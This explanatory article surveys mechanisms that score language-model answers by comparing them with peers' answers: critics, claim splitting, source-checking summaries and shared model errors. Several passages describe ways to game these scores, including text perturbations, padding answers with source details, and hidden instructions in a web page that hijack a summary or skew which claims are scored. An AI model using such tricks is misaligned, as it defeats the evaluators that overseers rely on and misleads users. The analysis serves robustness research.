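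A harder test is whether one pair's score is enough to detect a problematic answer. Robertson and Koyejo measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that a pair of faithful answers scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. With yes-or-no verdicts, an AUC of 0.75 could mean that the critic answers yes for 80 per cent of the faithful pairs and 30 per cent of the mixed ones. The critic's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 for translations and summaries but only 0.54 for peer reviews. The judge with the source text had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 for translations and summaries and 0.48 for peer reviews, and it needed many comparisons per answer to reach those values.

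The same model wrote the answers and compared them, which could have favoured the critic, so the researchers repeated part of the test with Llama 3.3 as the critic. On 100 medical abstracts, the critic separated the two groups by 6.7 standard deviations, twice as much as embedding cosine similarity did. On 30 literary translations, the two methods did about equally well, with wide margins of error.

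### Four attacks on the score

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered their study, and their plan included attacks on the scores. They ran four on summaries of Reddit posts: changing the case of letters at every fifth position, inserting six-character tags, adding a fixed run of X's, and inserting three-character markers at regular intervals. The table shows the AUC after each attack, with Lu and colleagues' method labeled "Direct prediction".

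| Attack | Critic | Direct prediction | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.66 | – |
| Letter case | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padding | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Markers | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The critic stayed above 0.70 throughout. Its raw scores rose by 0.03 to 0.11, so the attacks had some effect, but the critic could still tell most good pairs from bad ones. The researchers generated the tags and markers from the context. If two answers to one post had received the same tag, the tag alone would have revealed that they shared a task.

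Robertson and Koyejo added the AUC analysis to their plan during the study, when they also expanded from three datasets to ten and merged four categories of answer into two. Their originally planned measure was the distance between good-faith and problematic answers. Under attack, this distance fell by an average of 1.5 standard deviations from 7.2 for the critic and by 0.2 from 3.8 for direct prediction, so the critic still separated the groups better. The original plan also predicted that the scores would become steadily less useful as answers became shorter relative to their sources, but the scores worked best when answers were about a tenth as long as their sources.

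None of these attacks was tailored to the critic. Robertson and Koyejo point out that an agent could fill her answer with details from the source, useful or not, to make it easier to match. The data-processing inequality covers changes to a signal but not such additions.

### From verdicts on pairs to scores for answers

Comparing 30 agents with one another in both orders takes 870 verdicts per task. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, looks for a way to need fewer. He first averages an agent's scores against all the other agents on a task, which gives one number for each agent and task. He then models that number as

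score of agent *i* on task *j* ≈ ability of agent *i* − difficulty of task *j*.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists use to analyse exams, usually applies a model like this after a logarithmic transformation. Robertson leaves the scores untransformed. If the model is right, the gap between two agents should be the same on every task. On three of the earlier datasets, the gap typically changed by 0.08 to 0.15 from one task to another, on a scale from −1 to 1. The transformation made these discrepancies several times larger. But even without it, one comparison in twenty was off by about 0.5 or more, so the model describes averages better than single answers.

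The model lets a payer fill in missing scores. Robertson fitted it to a third of the scores for 30 agents on 200 medical abstracts and predicted scores he had held back. The typical error was 0.117, compared with 0.111 when he used 80 per cent of the scores. The two rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.97, so the smaller sample reproduces the critic's ranking, whether or not that ranking is correct. On peer reviews, the correlation was still 0.95, but the ranking separated faithful from problematic agents with an AUC of only 0.65.

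### Opposite conclusions about the same thing

Two answers can share a task but disagree in substance. In Robertson and Koyejo's peer-review experiment, faithful reviews averaged 0.90, while reviews that misreported the paper's results and low-effort reviews both averaged 0.89. Reviews by the conference's own reviewers averaged 0.82. An agent rewarded by this score would have had almost no reason to report the results correctly.

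Even the best possible critic would have this problem. Suppose agents review 1,000 drugs, and each review names the drug and calls it safe or unsafe. Suppose the name gives no clue to the verdict, and verdicts on the same drug agree as often as the two raters of photographs did. Two reviews that name the same drug and agree on the verdict are then 1,600 times as likely to occur on a shared task as on unrelated tasks. If the verdicts disagree, the ratio is 400. Both ratios are far above 1, so the critic answers yes in both cases. The score is 0.999 whether the agents report their verdicts honestly, reverse them or leave them out.

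Shannon information doesn't have this ceiling. The drug's name contributes 6.9 nats, and the verdict adds its full 0.19 nats. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off when comparing language model outputs: total variation is easier to estimate from a finite sample but can saturate quickly, while KL divergence is unbounded and sensitive to rare outputs.

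Xu and colleagues tested this weakness in 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic. Reversing a review's verdict had no statistically detectable effect on its score in two of three collections.

A payer can make payments depend on the verdict by hiding whatever identifies the task. If she removes the drugs' names before the critic sees the reviews, the ratios return to 1.6 and 0.4, and honest agents earn 0.3 while those who omit the verdict earn nothing. But in ordinary prose, nearly every sentence contains clues to the topic. Xu and colleagues instead split the peer answer into separate claims and ask the critic whether the agent's answer supports each one.

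## Breaking answers into claims, questions and comparisons

Two reviews of the same paper will almost never match word for word, but two reviewers can easily give the same answer to "Are the experiments large enough?" If a payer converts each text into answers to such questions, usually "yes", "no" or "doesn't say", she can use the older mechanisms for discrete labels. But she needs a way to choose the questions, and the payment can depend only on what they cover.

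### Rating the peer's claims

In the version of their mechanism that needs no token probabilities, Lu and colleagues have a chatbot rate each judgment in the peer's rewritten review from −3 to 3, according to how strongly the agent's review contradicts or supports it. A rating of 1 means the agent's review makes the judgment about twice as likely, 2 means four times and 3 means at least eight times. Negative ratings mean it makes the judgment less likely by the same factors. The agent's score is the sum of the ratings.

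Suppose an agent writes "The paper reads well, but two datasets can't support its conclusions", and her peer's review contains three claims:

| Peer's claim | Rating | Does the agent's review support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The writing is clear | 3 | Yes |
| There are too few datasets | 3 | Yes |
| The main proof has a gap | 0 | No |

The agent scores 6, which means her review makes the peer's three claims 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. Adding the ratings is correct only if the claims are independent, which Lu and colleagues assume.

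Their own sample output shows how easily this assumption fails. The chatbot rated nine judgments from a peer's review of a paper on neural networks and gave 14 points in all. (A misprint makes the first rating look like −3, but the explanation beside it describes support.) Seven of these points came from two remarks about the paper's figures, which the chatbot counted as support for three different complaints about plots. The same reviewer also questioned a step in a proof, but the chatbot never cited that remark.

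The score also leaves out half of the forecast. A complete forecast covers the claims the peer might have made but didn't, so an agent who makes a claim seem likely should lose points if the peer doesn't make it. Lu and colleagues drop this part because nobody has a list of every possible claim. Without this penalty, agents can expect to gain points by guessing. Suppose 30 per cent of reviews praise the writing, 10 per cent criticise it and the rest don't mention it. A reviewer who ignored the writing can expect 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points for praising it. A rating of 3 would also raise the probability of praise from 0.3 to 2.4, which is impossible. The ratings don't come from normalised probabilities, so the guarantee for direct prediction doesn't apply to them.

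Lu and colleagues ran the same tests on this method as on direct prediction. The table shows the average fall in score divided by its standard deviation.

| Data and change | Claim ratings | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, review replaced | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| Papers, half the sentences deleted | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Papers, half the judgments deleted | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Restaurants, review replaced | 0.19 | 0.46 |
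| Restaurants, half the sentences deleted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Restaurants, half the judgments deleted | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The 0.05 is not statistically significant. GPT-4 gave these ratings. With Llama 2 as the rater, replacing a conference review lowered the score by only 0.08 standard deviations, and deleting half of the review's sentences had no detectable effect. Claim ratings therefore depend heavily on how well the rating model reasons.

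### The share of claims an answer supports

In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues compute a claim-based score by splitting only the peer answer into claims. The score is the share of these claims that the critic finds supported in the agent's answer, minus the corresponding share for peer answers to unrelated tasks. In the example above, the agent's answer supports two of the three claims. If an unrelated review says that the writing is clear, the method is new and the baselines are missing, her answer supports one of those three, and her score is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Her remark about the writing adds nothing to her score because it supports a claim in both reviews.

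This share is another scoring function of the kind used in the variational form of total variation. On average, it can't exceed the total variation information between the agent's answer and the peer's claims, which can't exceed the information between the two full answers. Both limits hold even if the claims aren't independent. But they are only upper limits, and if honest answers score well below them, dishonest answers may score higher than honest ones.

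The reviews of 1,000 drugs illustrate both the benefit and the danger. A critic that compared whole reviews paid 0.999 whether or not they included a verdict. Now suppose each peer review becomes two claims, one that names the drug and one that gives the verdict. An agent who leaves out her verdict supports only half of them. But her incentive to give the right verdict depends on how the splitting model words the second claim. As before, suppose reviewers call 80 per cent of drugs safe, and a reviewer who thinks this one is unsafe expects her peer to agree with probability 0.4. Her expected score is:

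| What she writes | Claim says "Veltrin is safe" | Claim says "the drug is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not safe" | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| No verdict | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Safe" | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A claim that names Veltrin never matches a review of another drug, so there is no chance agreement to subtract, and a reviewer scores highest by repeating the common verdict. If the claim omits the name, "safe" also matches 80 per cent of unrelated reviews, and honest reporting scores highest again. A small change to the splitting prompt can therefore give reviewers a reason to lie.

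Xu and colleagues compared the methods with human ratings, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to split answers into claims and judge them. The table gives the rank correlations and includes GPT-5 mini as a direct judge for comparison.

| Method | Student reviews, first set | Student reviews, second set | Summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on whole answers | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
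| Claim ratings from −3 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Share of claims supported | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Direct judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Splitting the peer answer improved the critic on three of the four collections. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model judges single facts more reliably than long passages, and that this can make up for the details lost in splitting. The direct judge agrees with people more often, but manipulation raised its scores in most tests, whereas it never significantly raised the share-of-claims score.

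### Web sources that check one another

A search engine that writes summaries has a similar problem, because it must decide which web pages to trust. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) treats each page as an agent and rewards it with a place in the summary instead of money. To score a page, a language model drafts a summary from the other pages and splits the draft into claims. It then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. Because the draft excludes the page being scored, that page's author can't choose the claims used to score it.

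The payment is Dasgupta and Ghosh's, with claims as the tasks, and silence never counts as a match. If all claims are alike, the expected score against a peer is

2π(1 − π) × α₁α₂ × η₁η₂,

where π is the share of claims that are true, α₁ and α₂ are the shares of claims on which the two pages take a stance, and η₁ and η₂ are how much more often each page supports a true claim than a false one. Two pages that address every claim and are right 90 per cent of the time each have η = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If half the claims are true, they score 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

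A page's score rises in proportion to its η, and misreporting can only lower η. Honesty therefore gives the highest expected score, provided that the other pages are informative on average. However, a page only has to pass a threshold. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, no strategy does better than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the facts does strictly worse. A carefully placed threshold can also make honesty strictly better than any strategy that changes at least a chosen fraction of stances.

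The number of claims needed can be large. Suppose the pages are as good as those above, half the claims are true, and the search engine wants to deter a page from reversing a quarter of its stances. To limit the page's gain to 5 per cent of the value of being included, the published bound requires about 2,600 claims. Even then, a page that lies about a tenth of the claims would pass the threshold, so an advertiser could lie about its own product if it were accurate about everything else. Jiang and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a different rule, in which the probability of inclusion rises linearly with the score. Under that rule, honesty is strictly best with as few as three claims, if inclusion is valuable enough to justify the work. They prefer the threshold because the good and bad pages formed clearly separate groups in their experiments.

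For these experiments, a model wrote seven pages for each question. Four were faithful paraphrases of a reference answer, one was correct but very short, one was plausible but false, and one contained instructions meant to hijack the summary. The table shows how often the final summary correctly answered 1,100 Google queries from Natural Questions and 1,299 questions from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news and drugs.

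| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise all pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Tell the model to use majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Keep claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Remove pages with low scores | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large, but four paraphrases of one correct answer will agree far more than four pages by separate authors would. In another test, four added pages contradicted every claim. With the subtraction, they scored near zero, whereas counting majorities rewarded them and ranked the hijacking page above honest ones.

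The method still needs informed pages to outweigh misleading ones. Jiang and colleagues introduce it with the example of a traveller who asks what to do in Paris. Three pages warn of dangerous weather, and two promote an outdoor amusement park. If the park pages contradict the weather pages on every claim, each weather page has two peers that agree with it and two that contradict it. Its expected score is then zero, so it would fail any positive threshold. The weather pages score higher if the park pages don't mention the weather.

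### Questions that an instructor has already answered

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, score students' reviews of one another's homework against an instructor's review. Because they treat the instructor's review as the truth, their method is not yet peer prediction. A language model reads all the instructor's reviews of one homework problem and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then marks each student's review "agree", "disagree" or "not applicable" on every point. The instructor's reviews also show how common each mistake is.

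"Not applicable" works as "I don't know", and the method treats it as a forecast equal to the usual frequency. Suppose the base case is wrong in 20 per cent of submissions. The payments for this point are:

| Student's review | Instructor says wrong | Instructor says right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| Right | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values above correct the paper's formula for these labels, which swaps the payments for the two kinds of mistake and would let a student who hasn't read the homework profit by always writing "right". With the corrected values, that student expects a payment of 0.5 whatever she writes, while a student who knows the answer expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7.

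Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is optimal if the language model reads every text correctly and each student either knows the answer to a point or knows only its usual frequency. They also prove that a student who hasn't looked at the submission can't expect more than the "I don't know" score, even if the model makes errors, including any her text tricks it into making. Her text can't depend on what the submission contains, so whatever labels the model extracts from her text are no better than a blind guess.

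The assumption that students either know or don't know is important. Suppose a student thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the base case is wrong. Her expected payment is 0.625 for writing "wrong", 0.5 for silence and 0.375 for writing "right". The payment rewards her for moving in the correct direction from the usual 20 per cent, so she writes "wrong" even though she thinks the base case is probably right.

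Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 reviews from three university courses. The method's scores ranked students more consistently with their overall course grades than the instructor's own scores for the reviews did. However, only 59 students took part, and the overall grades partly depend on peer grading. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fits the payment to human scores, such as an instructor's grades, while keeping honesty optimal. A weighted average of payments that each reward honesty also rewards honesty, so the payer can give more weight to the points that instructors care about.

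If another student's review replaces the instructor's, the agent has to predict that student's opinion instead of the truth, and honesty may no longer be the best strategy under the old frequencies. Suppose each student judges the base case correctly 80 per cent of the time, but the payer still uses the old 20 per cent frequency for "wrong". A student who thinks the base case is right expects her peer to say "wrong" with probability 0.235, because either student could be mistaken. This exceeds 0.2, so she earns more by writing "wrong" herself. If each student is correct 90 per cent of the time, honesty is an equilibrium again, but it pays each of them 0.61, less than the 0.625 each would earn if both always wrote "right". The payer can fix both problems by estimating the frequencies from students' reports. The two 90 per cent students would then each earn 0.64 for honesty and 0.5 if both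 always wrote "right". As in the older methods, the payer needs many comparable submissions to make these estimates.

### Paying models to label an answer

A payer can also have one model write an answer and several others label it, for example as correct or incorrect. Peer Elicitation Games, a method from 2025, does this and rewards the labellers using *determinant-based mutual information*, which Yuqing Kong introduced in 2020. When there are two possible labels, the determinant of the table of joint probabilities is the product of the two matching entries minus the product of the two mismatched entries. For the raters of photographs, it is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. It is zero if the two raters' labels are unrelated.

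If a labeller reports yes with probability *a* when she thinks yes and with probability *b* when she thinks no, her strategy multiplies the determinant by *a* − *b*. This factor is 1 if she is honest, 0 if she always gives the same label and 0.5 if she reports half of her noes as yeses. It always lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches −1 only when she swaps the labels. Misreporting therefore can't increase the determinant's absolute value, whatever the other labeller does.

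The payer sees counts instead of probabilities, so she divides the tasks into two batches, makes a table of joint counts for each and pays the product of the two determinants. If a rater swaps the labels, both determinants change sign and the product stays the same, so the rater neither gains nor loses. For a batch of *n* tasks, the expected determinant of the counts is exactly *n*(*n* − 1) times the determinant of the true probabilities. With two tasks in each batch, honest raters therefore expect 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The method needs only 2*k* tasks for *k* labels, or four tasks for two labels, whereas Correlated Agreement needs enough tasks to learn which labels go together. But small batches make the payment erratic, and with four tasks honest raters receive nothing 88 per cent of the time.

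Payment also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 95 per cent are correct, the same raters' determinant falls from 0.15 to 0.0285. Because the payment depends on the square of the determinant, they earn about 28 times less. If every answer is correct, honest labellers earn nothing, because there is no variation for them to detect.

This payment rewards the labellers for reporting honestly on the text, but it doesn't reward the model for writing true text. If the model is trained to win the labellers' approval, its output will be truthful only to the extent that they can recognise the truth.

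### Asking which answer is better

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) is about comparisons, which also need only a few labels. Two judges can read the same pair of answers and say which is better. If the payer randomises the order, each answer comes first half the time, so the labels are evenly mixed even when almost every answer is correct. Judges who agree on 80 per cent of pairs would earn 0.3 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, compared with less than 0.06 for labelling answers when 95 per cent are correct.

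Comparisons also allow for differences in strictness. If one grader gives two essays 60 and 70 and another gives them 80 and 90, their marks differ but they agree on which essay is better. However, a comparison doesn't show how far apart the essays are or how good either one is. Judges can honestly agree on the better of two answers even when both are false. If both are good, the judges may agree little more often than chance, and the benefit of the even mix disappears.

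A ranking also contains less information than its number of comparisons suggests. Ranking ten answers gives 45 pairwise comparisons but at most 22 bits of information, because many of the comparisons follow from others. A payer who treats the 45 pairs as independent tasks will overestimate how much evidence she has.

### Who chooses the questions

In all the designs above, an agent can't choose the questions used to score her as long as they come from someone else's text, but she may still influence the questions used to score others. For speed, Jiang and colleagues divide the pages into two random groups and test each group on claims drawn from the other. Hidden instructions in one page could cause its group's draft to fill with claims that pages in the other group don't discuss. Those pages would then be silent on most claims, and their scores might drop below the threshold.

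Students can't manipulate Wu and Hartline's questions, because the questions come from reviews the instructor wrote. Wu and Hartline also try a version that scores only the two topics with the most distinct points, which is meant to exclude easy remarks about things like length. If the points came from students' reviews, a group of students could write dozens of small remarks about formatting, make formatting one of the two scored topics, and earn full marks without checking a proof.

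The payer's instructions also affect which details survive. Lu and colleagues tell the rewriting model to leave out specific details of a paper's content, including its methods and findings. This removes superficial overlap, but it may reduce a precise objection to "The reviewer questions the proof". GPT-4 didn't fully follow the instruction, since its sample output still names the lemma in question. Xu and colleagues list the splitting step among the sources of random error in their scores and suggest averaging over several splits, but averaging won't recover a detail that every split leaves out.

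An opinion also counts for more when it is split into more claims. In the three-claim example, the agent supports two thirds of her peer's claims. If the splitting model had turned the complaint about datasets into "There are two datasets" and "Two datasets are too few", she would have supported three quarters without knowing anything more.

### What the claims leave out

Xu and colleagues' method gives the same score to a reviewer who finds a real error in a proof and one who invents an error, if the peer never mentions the proof. The payer could also check whether the peer supports each claim in the agent's answer, but this would penalise the real finding along with the invented one. Jiang and colleagues don't penalise a page for claims that no other page discusses. Those claims can enter the summary once the page passes the threshold, so a page could pass because of its accurate common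 facts and also contribute a false claim that appears nowhere else.

Claims that are always accepted or rejected together cause opposite errors in different methods. Suppose every reviewer who complains about the datasets also says that the conclusions lack support. A report that makes this pair of complaints eight times as likely should earn 3 points, but Lu and colleagues' method awards 6. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the same dependence can remove the reward altogether. If every claim about Paris follows from the weather warning, the three honest pages support them all. The pages then agree as much across different claims as they do on the same claim, so the subtraction leaves them with zero. They can earn a positive score only if the draft also includes claims that they reject, which depends on what the summarising model put in it.

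Splitting an argument into claims also discards the reasoning that connects them. For example, a peer could accept all three statements in the argument "Drugs in this class lower blood pressure. Veltrin lowers blood pressure. Therefore Veltrin belongs to this class", but the third doesn't follow from the other two. If the splitting model removes "therefore", the agent's bad argument supports the peer's claims just as well as a good one would. The payer can add questions about whether each step follows, but she would have to write them herself, because a peer's answer rarely discusses the steps of another agent's argument. She would also need to combine the answers differently, because in an average over 20 steps, one invalid step lowers an agent's score by only 5 per cent, even if the whole conclusion depends on it.

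## Agreement without information: style, public context and shared errors

Two students who grade essays by length will agree on every essay without reading any of them. Comparing unrelated essays doesn't remove this agreement, because length varies from one essay to the next just as quality does. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that agents paid by peer prediction may therefore do better by coordinating on something easy to observe than by doing the work. Texts contain many such signals, including a paper's topic, its abstract and the usual phrases of a field. Language models can also agree because they learned the same mistakes.

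### Grading essays by their length

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example with numbers. Half of the essays are good and half are bad, half are well written and half are long. Quality and writing go together in 80 per cent of essays, while length is unrelated to either. Graders see the length without error, judge the writing correctly 90 per cent of the time and judge the quality correctly only 70 per cent of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, two graders who report the same feature earn:

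| Both graders report | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement across essays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Writing | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Graders earn six times as much by reporting length as by reporting quality. Reporting length is also an equilibrium, since a grader who reports quality while her peer reports length earns nothing.

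Honesty isn't an equilibrium in this example. If a grader's peer honestly reports quality, she matches him on 58 per cent of essays by reporting quality too, but on 59.6 per cent by reporting the writing. Her view of the writing is so much more accurate than her view of the quality that it better predicts his opinion of the quality. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because she knows the length, the writing and the quality, and reporting only the quality discards information she shares with her peer.

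Gao and colleagues prove that no payment formula can solve the problem if the payer sees only reports and doesn't know how the signals are distributed. Suppose a mechanism pays graders more for grading by quality than by length in one class. If the distributions of the quality and length signals were swapped in another class, the same mechanism would pay more for grading by length. If the two distributions were the same, it would pay equally for both, and graders would prefer length because it takes no effort. The payer therefore can't guarantee that careful, honest work is the equilibrium that agents like best.

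This theorem doesn't strictly cover the methods of Lu and colleagues, because they use a language model, which encodes some information about how reviews are distributed. But the model has no information about which parts of a review the payer values, so the methods also reward agreement about the topic.

### Paying for what the cheap signal leaves open

Kong and Schoenebeck's proposed remedy relies on careful agents knowing what careless ones would say. They illustrate this with the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida. An expert knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida, so if she is paid for agreement, she will say Florida too.

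The payer can instead collect low-effort signals too, such as length, and pay for information about quality that those signals don't already provide. In the simplest version, she compares only essays with the same low-effort signal. If every essay in the comparison is long, graders who report length always agree, whether they graded the same essay or different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Graders who report quality still earn 0.08.

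The general version uses *conditional mutual information*, the information that two answers share beyond what a third variable reveals. A grader who reports all three features shares 0.93 nats with a careful peer, while one who reports only length and writing shares 0.92, so judging the quality adds about 1 per cent. Once the payer conditions on the peer's views of length and writing, the first grader has 0.0115 nats of information about the peer's view of the quality, and the second has 0.0041. The second grader still has some because her peer occasionally misjudges the writing, and her own opinion of it helps to correct for that.

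Careful grading now earns nearly three times as much as skimming, but both amounts are tiny. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the payer would have to multiply the payments by about 424 to make careful grading worthwhile for the graders who find it easiest. These graders would then earn about 5 units per essay, and an error of 0.01 nats in the payer's estimate would change their pay by more than 4 units.

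The payer also has to know which signals take little effort to obtain. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest getting them from graders who have only 15 seconds per essay, or from a machine-learning model. But they acknowledge that agents could coordinate on a seemingly irrelevant feature, such as the third letter of the third word. Neither the payer nor a careful grader would think to report such a feature.

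### Giving the predictor the abstract

When the task is to review a paper, the payer already has a cheap signal in the abstract. Lu and colleagues use this in their Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism, which differs from their plain predictive mechanism only in that the predictor also reads the abstract θ:

*S*(*r*, *y*) = ln Q(*y* | *r*, θ).

Suppose the peer's review states the paper's topic and points out a gap in a proof. If the predictor is not given the abstract, a report that also states the topic might raise the predicted probability of the peer's statement of it from 0.01 to 0.5, which adds ln 50 = 3.9 nats to the score. If the predictor is given the abstract, that probability is already 0.5, so repeating the topic adds nothing. A report that points out the gap might raise the probability of the peer's remark about it from 0.02 to 0.2, which adds ln 10 = 2.3 nats with or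 without the abstract.

The guarantee has the same form as before, but all the information in it is conditional on the abstract. Let ε′ be the bound on the predictor's error when it also has the abstract. If the peer is careful and honest, then careful, honest work beats skimming by at least

I(X; Y | Θ, *f*(X)) − ε′,

and beats doing nothing by at least I(X; Y | Θ) − ε′, where Θ is the abstract as a random variable and *f*(X) is what a skimmer notices. An agent who alters a careful report can gain at most ε′.

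In the ideal case, the abstract determines everything the skimmer notices and contains nothing else of use in predicting a review. Suppose a skimmer's opinion of the writing follows from the abstract and is favourable half the time, while careful reviewers also share 0.19 nats about the soundness of the method. With a perfect predictor, the expected gains over submitting nothing are:

| Effort | Plain mechanism | With the abstract |
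|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Skimming | 0.69 | 0 |

Conditioning on the abstract reduces a skimmer's score from 78 per cent of a careful reviewer's to zero, but leaves the gap between them at 0.19. Xu and colleagues apply the same correction to GEM by including the abstract in the predictor's input both with and without the report.

The synopsis has to leave out some information about the item. Lu and colleagues assume that reviews are independent once the item is fixed, so an ideal predictor given the whole item would predict one review no better after seeing another, and every report would earn zero.

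### Human reviews against GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Lu and colleagues tested both mechanisms by replacing human reviews of ICLR 2020 papers with reviews that GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote after receiving the paper. They ran 500 tests of each kind and scored every review against another human review. The shares below again depend on the assumption that score changes follow a bell curve.

| Replacement | Average fall, plain | Share that fell | Average fall, with abstract | Share that fell |
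|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 review | 2.9 nats | 56% | 5.4 nats | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 review | 10.0 nats | 70% | 9.2 nats | 74% |

Both mechanisms ranked human reviews first, GPT-4 reviews second and GPT-3.5 reviews last. Supplying the abstract made the difference between human and GPT-4 reviews much clearer, which fits the theory if the GPT-4 reviews relied heavily on the abstract. Even then, the GPT-4 review scored at least as high as the human one in about a third of the tests.

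The two models date from November 2023, so this ranking doesn't show how current models compare with human reviewers. The comparison also favours human reviewers, because their reviews are likely to resemble other human reviews in ways unrelated to quality. The order of the two models is better evidence that the score tracks ability. So is a later finding by Xu and colleagues that larger models in the same family tend to score higher as reviewers.

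### Rewriting every answer in one format

In the tests above, GPT-4 first rewrote each review as a list of judgments, each beginning with a phrase such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer questions". Lu and colleagues also ran the tests on the original wording. The table gives the average fall in score divided by its standard deviation.

| Change to the human review | Original wording | Rewritten |
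|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a review of another paper | 1.75 | 1.01 |
| Half the sentences deleted | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Replaced by GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Replaced by GPT-4 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Replaced by GPT-3.5, abstract supplied | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Replaced by GPT-4, abstract supplied | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The original wording does better on the first two tests and worse on the next two. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because most reviewers begin by summarising the paper. One reviewer's summary helps to predict another's, so the score falls sharply when the summary disappears. GPT-4 can write a good summary too, and its reviews scored as high as human ones when the original wording was used. A payer who tested her method only by damaging reviews would therefore choose the version that rewards summaries.

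In the last two rows, the original wording separates GPT-4 from human reviewers better than the rewritten text does, but it barely separates GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues think the predictor is responding to style, since the two models write more like each other than like people. If so, scores based on the original wording partly measure whether a machine wrote the review.

Rewriting can remove the evidence for a judgment. One human reviewer objected that a paper's problem was already solved and cited the textbook exercise that solves it. In Lu and colleagues' sample output, a rewritten review of the same paper describes the problem only as "already well-understood". A bluffing reviewer's objection could have been rewritten the same way. The format also doesn't record how confident a reviewer is, so a passing doubt and a proven error can look identical after rewriting.

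### Errors that models share

To remove the effect of an abstract or a writing style from the score, the payer has to know what to remove. She can't remove the effect of false beliefs that language models share, because nobody has a list of them.

Suppose 50 of 100 drugs are safe, and two models rely on an outdated handbook that also lists 20 of the unsafe drugs as safe. Both models call the same 70 drugs safe and the other 30 unsafe, so they agree on every drug. Their verdicts on two different drugs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so each model earns 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. The pointwise mutual information of two "safe" verdicts is ln(0.7/0.49) = 0.36 nats, whether or not the drug is actually safe. If one model instead reports the correct verdict on every drug, it matches the other on only 80 drugs and its payment falls to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

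Shared errors can raise scores even more in text because they are often specific. If two models cite the same nonexistent clinical trial, reading one answer might raise the predictor's probability for the citation in the other from 0.001 to 0.5, a gain of 6.2 nats. A true statement that half of all answers contain can gain at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions usually had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. *Do Large Language Models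 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, found a rate of 87 per cent. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

Some wrong answers, such as Florida, are tempting to everyone, so random choice is a low baseline and human forecasters are a better one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

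Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be as informative as all nine:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

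The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and the expected number would have been below one if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

### Choosing models from different families

Comparing models from different companies is unlikely to eliminate shared errors. Kohli's nine judges already came from seven families. In Kim and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised the rate of identical mistakes by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

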